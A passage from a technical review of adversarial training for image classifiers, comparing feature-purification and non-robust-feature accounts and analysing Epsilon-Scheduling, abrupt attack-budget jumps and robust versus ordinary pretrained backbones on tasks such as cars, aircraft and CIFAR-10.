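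The starting weights don't change which network is best in this model. So if starting from cleanly trained weights produces a better network, training from random weights must not get as close to the best one.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest how that could happen. In their model, two features identify each class. Most images of the class contain both, but some contain only one. Ordinary training learns both features, because a network that has learned the first still needs the second for images that lack the first. Under attack, the second feature can do more harm than good at first, because it still contains its dense mixture, which the attacker can exploit even on images that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

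In Zhou and Pei's numerical example, 60% of images contain both features and 20% contain only the second. Each learned feature adds 1 to the correct class's score. The attack adds 0.9 to a wrong class's score through the first feature, which is already partly purified, and 2.4 through the second.

On images with both features, learning the second one raises the correct class's score from 1 to 2 but raises the competing score from 0.9 to 3.3, so the probability of the correct class falls from 52% to 21%. On images with only the second feature, that probability rises from zero to 20%. Across all images, the average probability falls by about 15 percentage points, so adversarial training does not favor learning the second feature. A model that starts from clean training has already learned it, and adversarial training can then purify it.

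Zhou and Pei chose these numbers themselves, so the example shows that adversarial training can miss a feature, not that it often does. Their experiments give some support. They adversarially trained two networks on CIFAR-10, both using the softened predictions of an ordinarily trained network as labels. The network with a clean start reached 83.45% clean accuracy and 56.80% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 82.50% and 55.72% for the network with a random start. The difference of about one point is small, and it may partly reflect the extra training. But the softened labels may also have given the random-start network some of the missing features, making the difference smaller.

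### Robust and non-robust features

Feature purification assumes that the useful features are basically sound. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that images contain many patterns that predict the class well but break under tiny changes. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, they treat a feature as a function *f* of the image, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label, and robust if some correlation remains after the worst permitted perturbation:

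$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but an adversary can make it misleading with a small change to the image. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features because both reduce the loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training has to stop the network from relying on the non-robust ones, so in this view a network that starts from clean training must give up a good deal of what it learned.

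To test whether the fragile patterns predict the class, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify ordinary test images. A network trained on this version still reached 43.7%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

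Ilyas et al. (2019) built a training set meant to contain only robust features. To make each example, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as a target image, then gave it the target's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good clean accuracy and some robustness.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, turned this view into a theory of training. In their model, a few patches of an image contain a strong, robust pattern, and many contain a weak, non-robust one. They proved that, starting from random weights, ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust patterns because they are so common, while adversarial training learns the robust ones.

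In a simulation with 16 patches, one patch had a robust pattern of strength 2 and the other 15 had non-robust patterns of strength 1. The attacker could change values by up to 1.2, enough to reverse a non-robust pattern but not a robust one. During adversarial training, the network at first learned mainly the non-robust patterns, reaching perfect clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed at zero. At around epoch 150, the attack stopped the network from learning those patterns any further, and it began to learn the robust one.

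Li and Li's theorems don't cover adversarial training that starts from a cleanly trained network, but it would probably begin roughly where this first phase ends. That could save the time the phase takes, but the network would still have to learn most of its robust features during adversarial training. In the sparse-coding model, the network has already learned most of them during clean training. The theories differ because they assume different data, and the sparse-coding data has no separate set of non-robust patterns that ordinary training could learn instead. The theorems therefore can't show which account applies to real images.

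### Evidence that separates the two accounts

The mislabelled training sets don't settle the question either, because fragile patterns can predict the class in both accounts. In the sparse-coding model, the direction of the dense mixture is correlated with the label, and a small perturbation can reverse it, so it also meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that adding dense mixtures to training images would resemble the mislabelling experiment. The accounts differ on whether these patterns are small impurities in otherwise sound features or separate features that the network has to stop using.

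Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, re-examined the fragile patterns and found that some attacks don't use predictive features. They attacked one network and checked whether the changed image also affected the outputs of four others, trained in the same way from different random weights. If the other outputs changed too, the attack had probably altered a pattern that predicts the class. If they hardly changed, the attack had exploited what Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to the attacked network.

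For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 had little effect on the other networks, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes of vulnerability, but at the usual budget, predictive patterns account for nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network. The test can't distinguish separate non-robust features from dense mixtures, however, because an attack on a dense mixture should also affect other networks.

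If the fragile patterns were separate from the robust ones, removing them from the images should keep ordinary training from learning them. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the robust training set, which is meant to leave these patterns out, and found that it helped only against weak attacks. Against attacks of size 3/255, the network trained on it had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255, it had only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also worked on the other networks, so the network had probably learned fragile patterns again.

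This fits the purification account, in which ordinary training adds dense mixtures even to pure features. Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 experiment is also consistent with that account, since ordinary training of the later layers left the network with no robust accuracy even though the earlier layers were robust. The result also makes Li and Li's experiments on real images harder to interpret, because they used training sets of this kind to track how well networks learned robust features. If the robust set still contains non-robust features, high accuracy on it doesn't prove that a network learned only robust ones.

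The loss of clean accuracy in Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiment, however, suggests that adversarial training also removed patterns that had helped with unaltered images. Removing only a mixture that hardly affects those images should barely lower clean accuracy, which in their theory stays close to perfect after adversarial training. But their ResNet-34 fell from 93.9% to 73.7% when they trained it adversarially at 8/255 from a clean start. Some of this 20-point drop may be due to the network's limited size or to overfitting.

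Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, take a middle position that fits both findings. They propose that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with the larger patterns behind robust features, while others respond to unrelated quirks of the dataset. Adversarial training that starts from a clean model could then keep much of a feature while weakening its response to the small patterns, at some loss of clean accuracy. Crawford and colleagues also favour this entanglement as the reason non-robust features return when a network trains on the robust set.

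A fuller test would start from a clean-trained network with no frozen layers and track its weights and clean accuracy through a full run of adversarial training. Most units should stay close to their starting weights even late in the run if purification is the main process, but should drift away as robust accuracy rises if the network has to replace many of its features. The test would also need to match up units that have only swapped places, which would otherwise look changed.

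## Robust fine-tuning when the pretrained model does not yet know the task

Adversarial training can keep and refine a useful feature only if the network already relies on it. A non-robust backbone may have suitable features for a new task, but its untrained output layer doesn't use them yet. When Ngnawé and colleagues applied the full attack to a network in this state, the network learned the task late or hardly at all in many runs. Gradually raising the perturbation budget prevented most of these failures, but a sudden jump to the full budget could ruin even a network that had already learned the task.

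### Starting with the full attack

The study, published by Ngnawé and colleagues at ICLR 2026, combines six non-robust backbones with five small datasets. Four of the backbones, ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50, had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, came from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together to match pictures with their captions. One dataset, Caltech256, covers 257 classes of varied objects. The other four require finer distinctions between 100 aircraft variants, 196 car models, 200 bird species or 120 dog breeds.

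Every run lasted 50 epochs, updated all the weights and used seven APGD steps per attack. The optimiser was AdamW, which scales each weight's update using that weight's recent gradients. The learning rate rose during a warm-up and then fell along a cosine curve.

Ngnawé and colleagues first kept the perturbation budget constant throughout fine-tuning, testing values from 1/255 to 9/255 on ViT-B and Swin-B. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and at 4/255 it was always at least 10% lower. They call a large shortfall like this suboptimal transfer.

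Adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy, so a drop alone doesn't show that training went wrong. The Swin-B results on the aircraft task are clearer evidence of failure. With a fixed budget of 4/255, the model finished at 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% robust accuracy. When the budget rose gradually to 4/255, the same backbone reached 73.8% and 32.0%. Far better weights therefore existed, but training with the fixed budget didn't reach them.

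How much accuracy a network loses depends on the backbone as well as the task. At 4/255, Swin-B had higher clean accuracy on birds (72.3%) than on dogs (61.9%), while ViT-B had higher clean accuracy on dogs (56.4%) than on birds (42.8%).

The failures begin early in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out validation images rose from the first epoch. In robust fine-tuning with a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues measure this delay as the time until validation accuracy passes 5%. Across their runs, longer delays went with more severe suboptimal transfer, with a correlation above 90%.

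Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because a run that never passes 5% has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. A stronger attack could also lengthen the delay and lower final accuracy without the delay causing the low accuracy. The correlation therefore can't show that a longer delay lowers final accuracy.

Longer training might be enough to overcome the delay. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports one case where it helped. A Swin that needed 20 epochs at most settings on a flower dataset needed 40 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. But that network had a robust backbone, and training updated only small added modules. Ngnawé and colleagues trained every network for 50 epochs, so it is unknown how many of the failed ones would have learned the task eventually.

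When Swin-B trained on cars at a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, the loss under attack hardly fell in the first 20 epochs, and the loss on unaltered images was almost equal to it. During the delay, the network was therefore probably close to a constant classifier, like the randomly initialised networks on their plateau.

A model with a pretrained backbone can end up giving every class a similar score because its new output layer starts with random weights. The attack can shift the backbone's non-robust features a long way, so at first the output layer has few reliable predictors of the class, and similar scores keep the loss down. Each update also changes the backbone before the output layer has learned which features matter. Ngnawé and colleagues believe this distorts features the task needs, which is plausible, but they infer it from accuracies and losses without measuring the features.

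### Epsilon-Scheduling

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the network learn the task first and then raises the budget in a straight line. In epoch *t*, the budget is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set *T*₁ to 12 and *T*₂ to 37. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero until epoch 12, reaches 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37 on. Setting both values to zero gives the fixed budget, and setting only *T*₁ to zero gives the linear increase that others had used for training from random weights.

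Both settings come from Swin-B on aircraft, one of the worst cases. The first is 12 clean epochs, which seemed enough to learn the task because the network reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11. The second comes from the fixed-budget runs, where the average delay lasted until about epoch 37. Every backbone and task used the same two values.

To compare the results, they introduced a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets up to the target:

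$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]}(f)=\frac1\varepsilon\int_0^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_{u}(f)\,du.$$

In practice, they measure accuracy at attack budgets spaced 1/255 apart and join the points with straight lines. Suppose a network's accuracy is 80% without an attack and 70%, 58%, 46% and 36% at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. The two end values count half, so expected robustness is (40 + 70 + 58 + 46 + 18)/4, or 58%.

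Expected robustness is a suitable measure when attacks of every size up to the target are equally likely. If an attacker always uses the full budget, only the 36% matters. Higher clean accuracy alone can also raise expected robustness, so it should be reported alongside the two usual accuracies.

The table gives the results for Swin-B at 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten steps of APGD.

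| Task | Fixed budget: clean / robust / expected (%) | Scheduled budget: clean / robust / expected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 / 6.1 | 73.8 / 32.0 / 53.8 |
| Cars | 60.2 / 29.7 / 44.7 | 84.7 / 43.2 / 66.4 |
| Birds | 72.3 / 41.9 / 57.6 | 82.3 / 41.6 / 63.8 |
| Dogs | 61.9 / 26.9 / 44.2 | 72.7 / 24.3 / 48.5 |
| Caltech256 | 80.0 / 57.2 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 / 72.0 |

The schedule raised clean accuracy on all five tasks, but it raised robust accuracy only on aircraft and cars, where the fixed budget had done the most damage. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the scheduled networks still had robust accuracies of 31.4% on aircraft and 42.0% on cars, so the weaker test doesn't explain these two gains.

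Over all 30 combinations of backbone and task at 4/255, the schedule gave higher clean accuracy and higher expected robustness every time. It gave higher robust accuracy in 21. At 8/255, it again won all 30 comparisons on the first two measures, and 27 on robust accuracy. (Ngnawé and colleagues count 28, but their own figures show three losses, one of them by 0.03 points.)

The averages over the five tasks show how strongly the fixed budget affected each backbone.

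| Backbone | 4/255, fixed: clean / robust (%) | 4/255, scheduled: clean / robust (%) | 8/255, fixed: clean / robust (%) | 8/255, scheduled: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
| Swin-B | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |
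| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |

The CLIP backbones did worst when the perturbation budget was fixed at 4/255, but the CLIP ConvNeXt was the most robust of all six backbones when the budget increased gradually. Researchers who compare backbones only with a fixed budget could therefore reject the best one. The gradual increase also helped ResNet-50, whereas earlier work on training from random weights had found that it did little for residual networks.

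### Tasks the backbone already knows

At 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in nine combinations: four on dogs, three on Caltech256 and two on birds. All nine used backbones trained on ImageNet labels, and none used CLIP. On dogs, the fixed budget's advantage for these four backbones was 2.6 to 5.3 points, while both CLIP backbones were far more robust with the schedule. The dog images come from ImageNet, so the four backbones had probably learned to tell many of the breeds apart before fine-tuning.

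A backbone that already has suitable features needs less protection from the early attacks. The schedule's drawback is that it leaves only about 13 epochs of training against the full attack, compared with 50 for the fixed budget. This drawback is clear for ResNet-50 on Caltech256, where the schedule raised clean accuracy from 67.5% to 76.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 40.0% to 34.7%.

Results on Imagenette, whose classes come from ImageNet but still need a new output layer, support the same interpretation. With a fixed budget of 4/255, Swin-B reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy, and the schedule added only 1.5 and 0.4 points. At 8/255, the gains were 3.3 and 2.9 points. An untrained output layer therefore doesn't stall learning by itself. It seems to matter most when the backbone's features also have to change considerably. But Imagenette is both easy and familiar to the model,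 and these results can't separate the effects of ease and familiarity.

### The order of weak and strong attacks

A scheduled run uses weaker attacks on average than a fixed-budget run, which could by itself explain the higher clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues came close to ruling this out in one experiment, where they drew each epoch's budget uniformly at random between zero and the target. The average budget is then half the target, about the same as the schedule's average over 50 epochs, so the two methods differ mainly in when the strong attacks occur.

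| Backbone and task, target 4/255 | Fixed: clean / robust (%) | Random each epoch: clean / robust (%) | Scheduled: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 30.1 / 7.9 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| Swin-B, cars | 60.2 / 29.7 | 70.9 / 35.3 | 84.7 / 43.2 |
| ResNet-50, cars | 4.2 / 2.9 | 43.1 / 8.9 | 70.0 / 19.3 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.8 / 1.6 | 8.1 / 3.9 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 83.5 / 55.5 | 85.4 / 56.4 |

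Random budgets helped on the harder tasks, but much less than the schedule did. The CLIP ConvNeXt finished at 8.1% clean accuracy on cars with random budgets and at 90.9% with the schedule. A few strong attacks in the early epochs were apparently enough to keep its accuracy low, even though half the random budgets were below 2/255. The order of the budgets made little difference on Caltech256.

Ngnawé and colleagues also tried setting the length of the clean phase automatically. In this version, the clean phase ends once validation accuracy has changed by no more than 2% for five epochs, and the budget then rises steadily until the end of training. This prevented suboptimal transfer about as well as the fixed settings. On cars, Swin-B reached 84.2% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 38.4%, almost five points lower than with the standard schedule. The automatic version reaches the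 target budget only at the end, so the network hardly trains against the full attack.

### Jumping straight to the full attack

The most informative experiment varies *T*₁ and *T*₂ for Swin-B on cars. When the two are equal, training switches from unaltered images to the full attack between one epoch and the next. All the runs lasted 50 epochs.

| Clean epochs (*T*₁) | Full budget from epoch (*T*₂) | Target 4/255: clean / robust (%) | Target 8/255: clean / robust (%) |
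|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 36.2 / 10.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 / 44.7 | 63.3 / 21.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 / 29.5 | 4.2 / 2.4 |
| 5 | 12 | 78.4 / 48.2 | 68.0 / 24.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
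| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| 25 | 37 | 84.0 / 39.5 | 78.4 / 21.0 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 / 24.8 | 81.0 / 12.1 |

(The fixed-budget run has a slightly higher robust accuracy here than in the main comparison, 31.9% instead of 29.7%, and a lower clean accuracy at 8/255, 6.5% instead of 13.2%. These differences are far smaller than the effects that matter.)

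When the perturbation size jumped to 4/255 after 12 clean epochs, validation accuracy immediately fell back to its initial level and never recovered, leaving the network at 1.9% clean accuracy. When the perturbation size instead increased gradually until epoch 30 after the same 12 clean epochs, the network reached 83.0% clean and 47.3% robust accuracy. Both networks had learned the task equally well when the attacks began, so an accurate start can't be sufficient for successful adversarial training.

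Lack of time can't explain this collapse, because the network still had 38 epochs against the full attack after the jump at epoch 12. The fixed-budget run, which began with an untrained output layer, started learning after about 25 epochs and finished at 60.2%. For an abrupt attack at 4/255, the accurate network was therefore a worse starting point than the backbone it came from.

The loss curves suggest why. Ordinary fine-tuning steadily lowered the loss on unaltered images but raised the loss under attack. Once the loss under attack exceeds that of a constant classifier (ln 196, or about 5.3, here), making the output constant is a quick way to lower it. This may have happened in Shaeiri and colleagues' unsuccessful clean starts. After the jump at epoch 25, the network scored 0.8% with and without an attack at both budgets, which is consistent with it giving every image the same label.

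With a ramp, the first attacks are too weak to reverse most of the network's answers, so small changes to its features can keep the loss low. By the time the attacks are stronger, the network can already withstand the weaker ones. The ramp need not be long. Raising the attack strength from epoch 5 to epoch 12, in steps of about 0.6/255, gave 78.4% clean and 48.2% robust accuracy, compared with 64.2% and 29.5% for a jump at epoch 5.

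Clean epochs still help when the perturbation budget is raised gradually. Two runs reached the full 4/255 at epoch 12 and trained identically from then on. One had raised the budget from the start, while the other had first trained on unaltered images for five epochs. The second finished 10.7 points higher in clean accuracy and 8.0 points higher in robust accuracy. At 8/255, the gains were 31.8 and 13.7 points. The compared runs had the same training length and the same number of epochs at full strength, so the benefit must come from the early epochs.

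For ramps that end at epoch 30, 12 clean epochs added 4.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. The gain in robust accuracy is less certain. All the accuracies on cars are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests a test set of 1,000 images. With that many images, each robust accuracy would have a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

A clean phase that lasts too long reduces robustness. With 25 clean epochs and a ramp to the end of training, clean accuracy was 84.3%, but robust accuracy at 4/255 was only 24.8%, below even the fixed-budget run. The standard setting of 12 and 37 epochs isn't the best for this task either. Ending the ramp at epoch 30 raised robust accuracy by about four points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

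### Why the same jump works elsewhere

An abrupt start doesn't always destroy an accurate network. Gupta and colleagues switched straight to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Singh and colleagues started from accurate ImageNet models at a constant 4/255. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) may be a newer example. They trained ImageNet backbones adversarially for 40 epochs at 8/255 and describe no gradual increase in the budget.

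| ViT-B on | Before adversarial training: clean / robust (%) | After adversarial training: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 0.0 | 85.0 / 43.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1 / 0.0 | 64.1 / 24.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.9 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 18.6 |

Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Wang and colleagues label the networks in the middle column only as pretrained, but those networks must already have learned the task, because a backbone with an untrained output layer couldn't classify 96% of CIFAR-10 correctly. If adversarial training started from these networks, it switched abruptly from clean to adversarial examples, and it succeeded at twice the perturbation budget that ruined the network on cars.

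Task difficulty is one possible reason for the difference. The number of classes doesn't explain it, because TinyImageNet has 200 classes, about as many as the car task, and ImageNet has 1,000. But the cars in the car task look much more alike than most TinyImageNet or ImageNet classes. Small differences between similar cars may be easier for an attacker to erase, so a network that relies on them could lose more accuracy when the attack begins.

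The amount of training data differs even more. The standard training set for the car task has about 8,000 images, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-10, 100,000 for TinyImageNet and over a million for ImageNet. The 38 epochs after the jump on cars therefore cover about 310,000 images, counting repeats, which is fewer than seven epochs on CIFAR-10. On a large dataset, a network that loses its features at the switch has enough images to learn them again. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, the training loss also rose sharply when the attacks began, but then fell. With about 40 images of each car model, a network may be unable to relearn the features it got from ImageNet.

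This explanation seems the most likely, though a small dataset alone doesn't prevent learning under attack. Imagenette has roughly ten thousand training images, about as many as the car task, and a fixed budget worked well there. But it has ten familiar classes with around a thousand images each, so the backbone had much less to learn.

The learning rate at the switch could also matter. On CIFAR-10, switching worked worse after the learning rate had dropped. That can't be the problem on cars, because a cosine curve over 50 epochs, ignoring warm-up, is still at 86% of its peak at epoch 12. The learning rate may instead have been too high for the first attacks on an accurate network. Unlike Singh and colleagues, Ngnawé and colleagues did not restart the learning-rate schedule when the attacks began. But the learning rate alone doesn't explain why the jump at epoch 5, when the cosine curve was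 even closer to its peak, did so much less harm at 4/255.

AdamW could make a sudden jump worse. It divides each update by a running average of how large the recent gradients have been, and these are usually small once a network fits its training images. When the attack makes them large, the average takes many updates to catch up. Suppose a weight's gradient jumps from almost zero to a steady value. With AdamW's usual settings, the size of its update after *k* steps, relative to the normal size, is

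$$\frac{1-0.9^{k}}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{k}}},$$

which peaks at about 6.6 after a dozen steps. A longer clean phase leaves smaller gradients, so this could explain why the later jump was more harmful. A gradual increase would give the average time to adjust.

Wang and colleagues succeeded with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such running average, but that doesn't prove that AdamW causes the collapse. Updates in stochastic gradient descent grow in proportion to the gradient, so a sudden jump can produce very large steps there too. Mo and colleagues saw gradients explode at the start of adversarial training until they clipped them. Repeating the jump at epoch 12 with clipping, or with a learning rate that restarts from a low value, would show whether the size of the first updates causes the collapse.

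### How the settings were chosen

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for the fixed budget and reused the same values for the schedule. The schedule's advantage therefore doesn't come from more careful tuning, and it might grow if these values were tuned for the schedule.

Some of the worst fixed-budget results may reflect poorly chosen settings, however. The search selected settings by clean accuracy, stopped unpromising runs early and lasted only 30 minutes per combination, while a single full run took 15 minutes to an hour. On the aircraft task, accuracy stayed near zero for more than 30 epochs, so every setting would have had almost the same accuracy in a short search, which could easily have discarded one that worked later. The same may be true of the results for the abrupt jumps, which were not tuned separately.

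*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), by several of the same researchers, is relevant to this doubt. It compares 40 backbones at a fixed 4/255, tuning the settings for each combination and using separate learning rates for the backbone and the output layer. A lower rate for the backbone could protect its features while the output layer learns. After 50 epochs, convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining on large labelled datasets often did best, so training at a fixed 4/255 can give competitive results. These results don't show that separate rates solve the problem on the hardest tasks. In the later study, ConvNeXt-B also had the best average of the six backbones at a fixed 4/255, but it finished at 7.6% clean accuracy on aircraft.

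### Follow-ups in 2026

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the scheduling experiments by October 2026. The nearest parallel is *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which trains networks that classify the nodes of a graph and raises the perturbation budget linearly from zero. Without this gradual increase, training became erratic, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. However, the method also adds a penalty that compares the network with its own state on unaltered data, which means little before the network has learned anything. Early training may therefore be difficult for a different reason than in image networks.

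Wang and colleagues offer another possible way to protect what a network has learned. They first run adversarial training for one epoch to find the weights with the largest gradients under attack. They then train only these, about 5% of the weights in the layers they consider, and keep the rest at their starting values. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 82.6% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy this way, compared with 85.0% and 43.6% when all the weights were trained. The choice of weights mattered, since training a random 5% gave only 52.3% and 11.9%. Freezing most of the weights should limit how much the first attacks can distort the network, but the method's value for suboptimal transfer is unknown until someone tries it on a task such as aircraft or cars.

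Researchers often avoid the untrained output layer with CLIP models, which can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes the usual adversarial fine-tuning as training this text-based classifier at a fixed budget. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) stays even closer to the original training by matching attacked web images with their captions. At a budget of 1/255, its model averaged 35.6% robust accuracy over a range of classification datasets.

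The CLIP models that keep their text-based classifier do learn under attack at 1/255, while the CLIP backbones with new output layers mostly failed at a fixed 4/255. The text-based classifier may be the reason, since it lets the network make meaningful predictions from the first batch. But the smaller attack budget could explain the difference just as well. Training CLIP's own classifier on the car or aircraft images at a fixed 4/255 would separate the two explanations.

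## Whether the pretrained model must itself be robust

All six backbones in the scheduling experiments came from ordinary pretraining. Several groups had already argued against this, claiming that a network becomes robust on a new task only if its backbone was robust beforehand, however accurate that backbone is on unaltered images. A robust backbone usually helps, but how much depends on the amount of training data, how many weights can change, and whether the network already performs the task well.

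### Adversarial pretraining on the same images

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 images without labels. Each network learned one of three tasks: choosing the patch that fits a gap in an image (Selfie), identifying how far an image had been rotated (Rotation), or finding the order of shuffled pieces (Jigsaw). They ran this pretraining with and without adversarial attacks. They then kept the first three blocks of the network, gave the rest new random weights, and trained the whole network adversarially on the labelled images at 8/255.

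| Pretraining | Selfie: clean / robust (%) | Rotation: clean / robust (%) | Jigsaw: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 | 84.72 / 47.22 |
| Without attacks | 85.56 / 50.42 | 86.66 / 50.95 | 85.18 / 50.94 |
| With attacks | 86.02 / 51.05 | 85.66 / 50.40 | 84.50 / 49.61 |

Adding attacks to the pretraining made little difference to the final robust accuracy, changing it by +0.6 points for Selfie, −0.6 for Rotation and −1.3 for Jigsaw. Chen and colleagues emphasise that adversarial pretraining with Selfie raised robust accuracy by 3.83 points, but ordinary pretraining with Selfie raised it by 3.20. Adding attacks made little difference to speed either. The network reached its best result in 46 to 50 epochs after adversarial pretraining, 45 to 60 after ordinary pretraining and 99 without pretraining.

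The pretrained weights also lost their robustness easily. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of the adversarially pretrained networks on unaltered images, robust accuracy fell to 0% for all three puzzles.

These results give little reason to prefer a robust backbone. But both kinds of pretraining used the same CIFAR-10 images as the final training, so the results may not apply to a backbone trained adversarially on ImageNet, which adds over a million new images.

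### Robust backbones from ImageNet

In *TWINS* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues compared three starting points for a ResNet-50: random weights, an ordinary ImageNet backbone, and a backbone trained adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255. (This Liu belongs to neither of the groups mentioned earlier.) They trained each network for 60 epochs at a fixed 8/255 and tested it with ten steps of PGD.

| Task | Random start: clean / robust (%) | Non-robust backbone: clean / robust (%) | Robust backbone: clean / robust (%) |
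|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 49.0 / 31.8 | 64.7 / 39.9 | 75.9 / 48.4 |
| Birds | 12.4 / 3.7 | 53.3 / 19.7 | 65.7 / 26.6 |
| Dogs | 7.3 / 3.6 | 42.0 / 13.3 | 60.1 / 19.8 |

The robust backbone gave 6.5 to 8.5 points more robust accuracy than the ordinary one on all three tasks. But ordinary pretraining supplied about half or more of the total gain over a random start on each task, so "indispensable", Liu and colleagues' word for robust pretraining, is too strong. On birds, the ordinary backbone added 16 points to the robust accuracy of the random start, and the robust backbone added another 7.

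The ordinary ResNet-50 also did much better in the *TWINS* runs than in the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, where it reached only 53.6% clean and 26.8% robust accuracy on Caltech256 at a fixed budget of 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues trained with AdamW for 50 epochs on about 15,000 images, whereas the *TWINS* runs used stochastic gradient descent and about 27,500 images. A non-robust backbone's accuracy at a fixed budget therefore depends partly on the training settings and the amount of data.

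The pretraining budget seems to matter less than one might expect. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues tried backbones adversarially pretrained at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. After ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, their robust accuracies under AutoAttack were 24.8%, 25.8%, 23.5% and 27.7%, so the weakest pretraining attack came within three points of the strongest. They did not include a non-robust backbone, so the comparison can't show how much a slightly robust backbone improves on a non-robust one.

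The paper's main proposal, TWINS, tries to keep more of the backbone's robustness during fine-tuning. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share all their weights outside these layers. One copy normalises in the usual way, and the other keeps the means and standard deviations from robust pretraining. Across five tasks, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21 points. Replacing the stored values with means of zero and standard deviations of one removed much of the benefit, so the robust backbone's statistics do seem useful.

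### Why a new output layer can't repair fragile features

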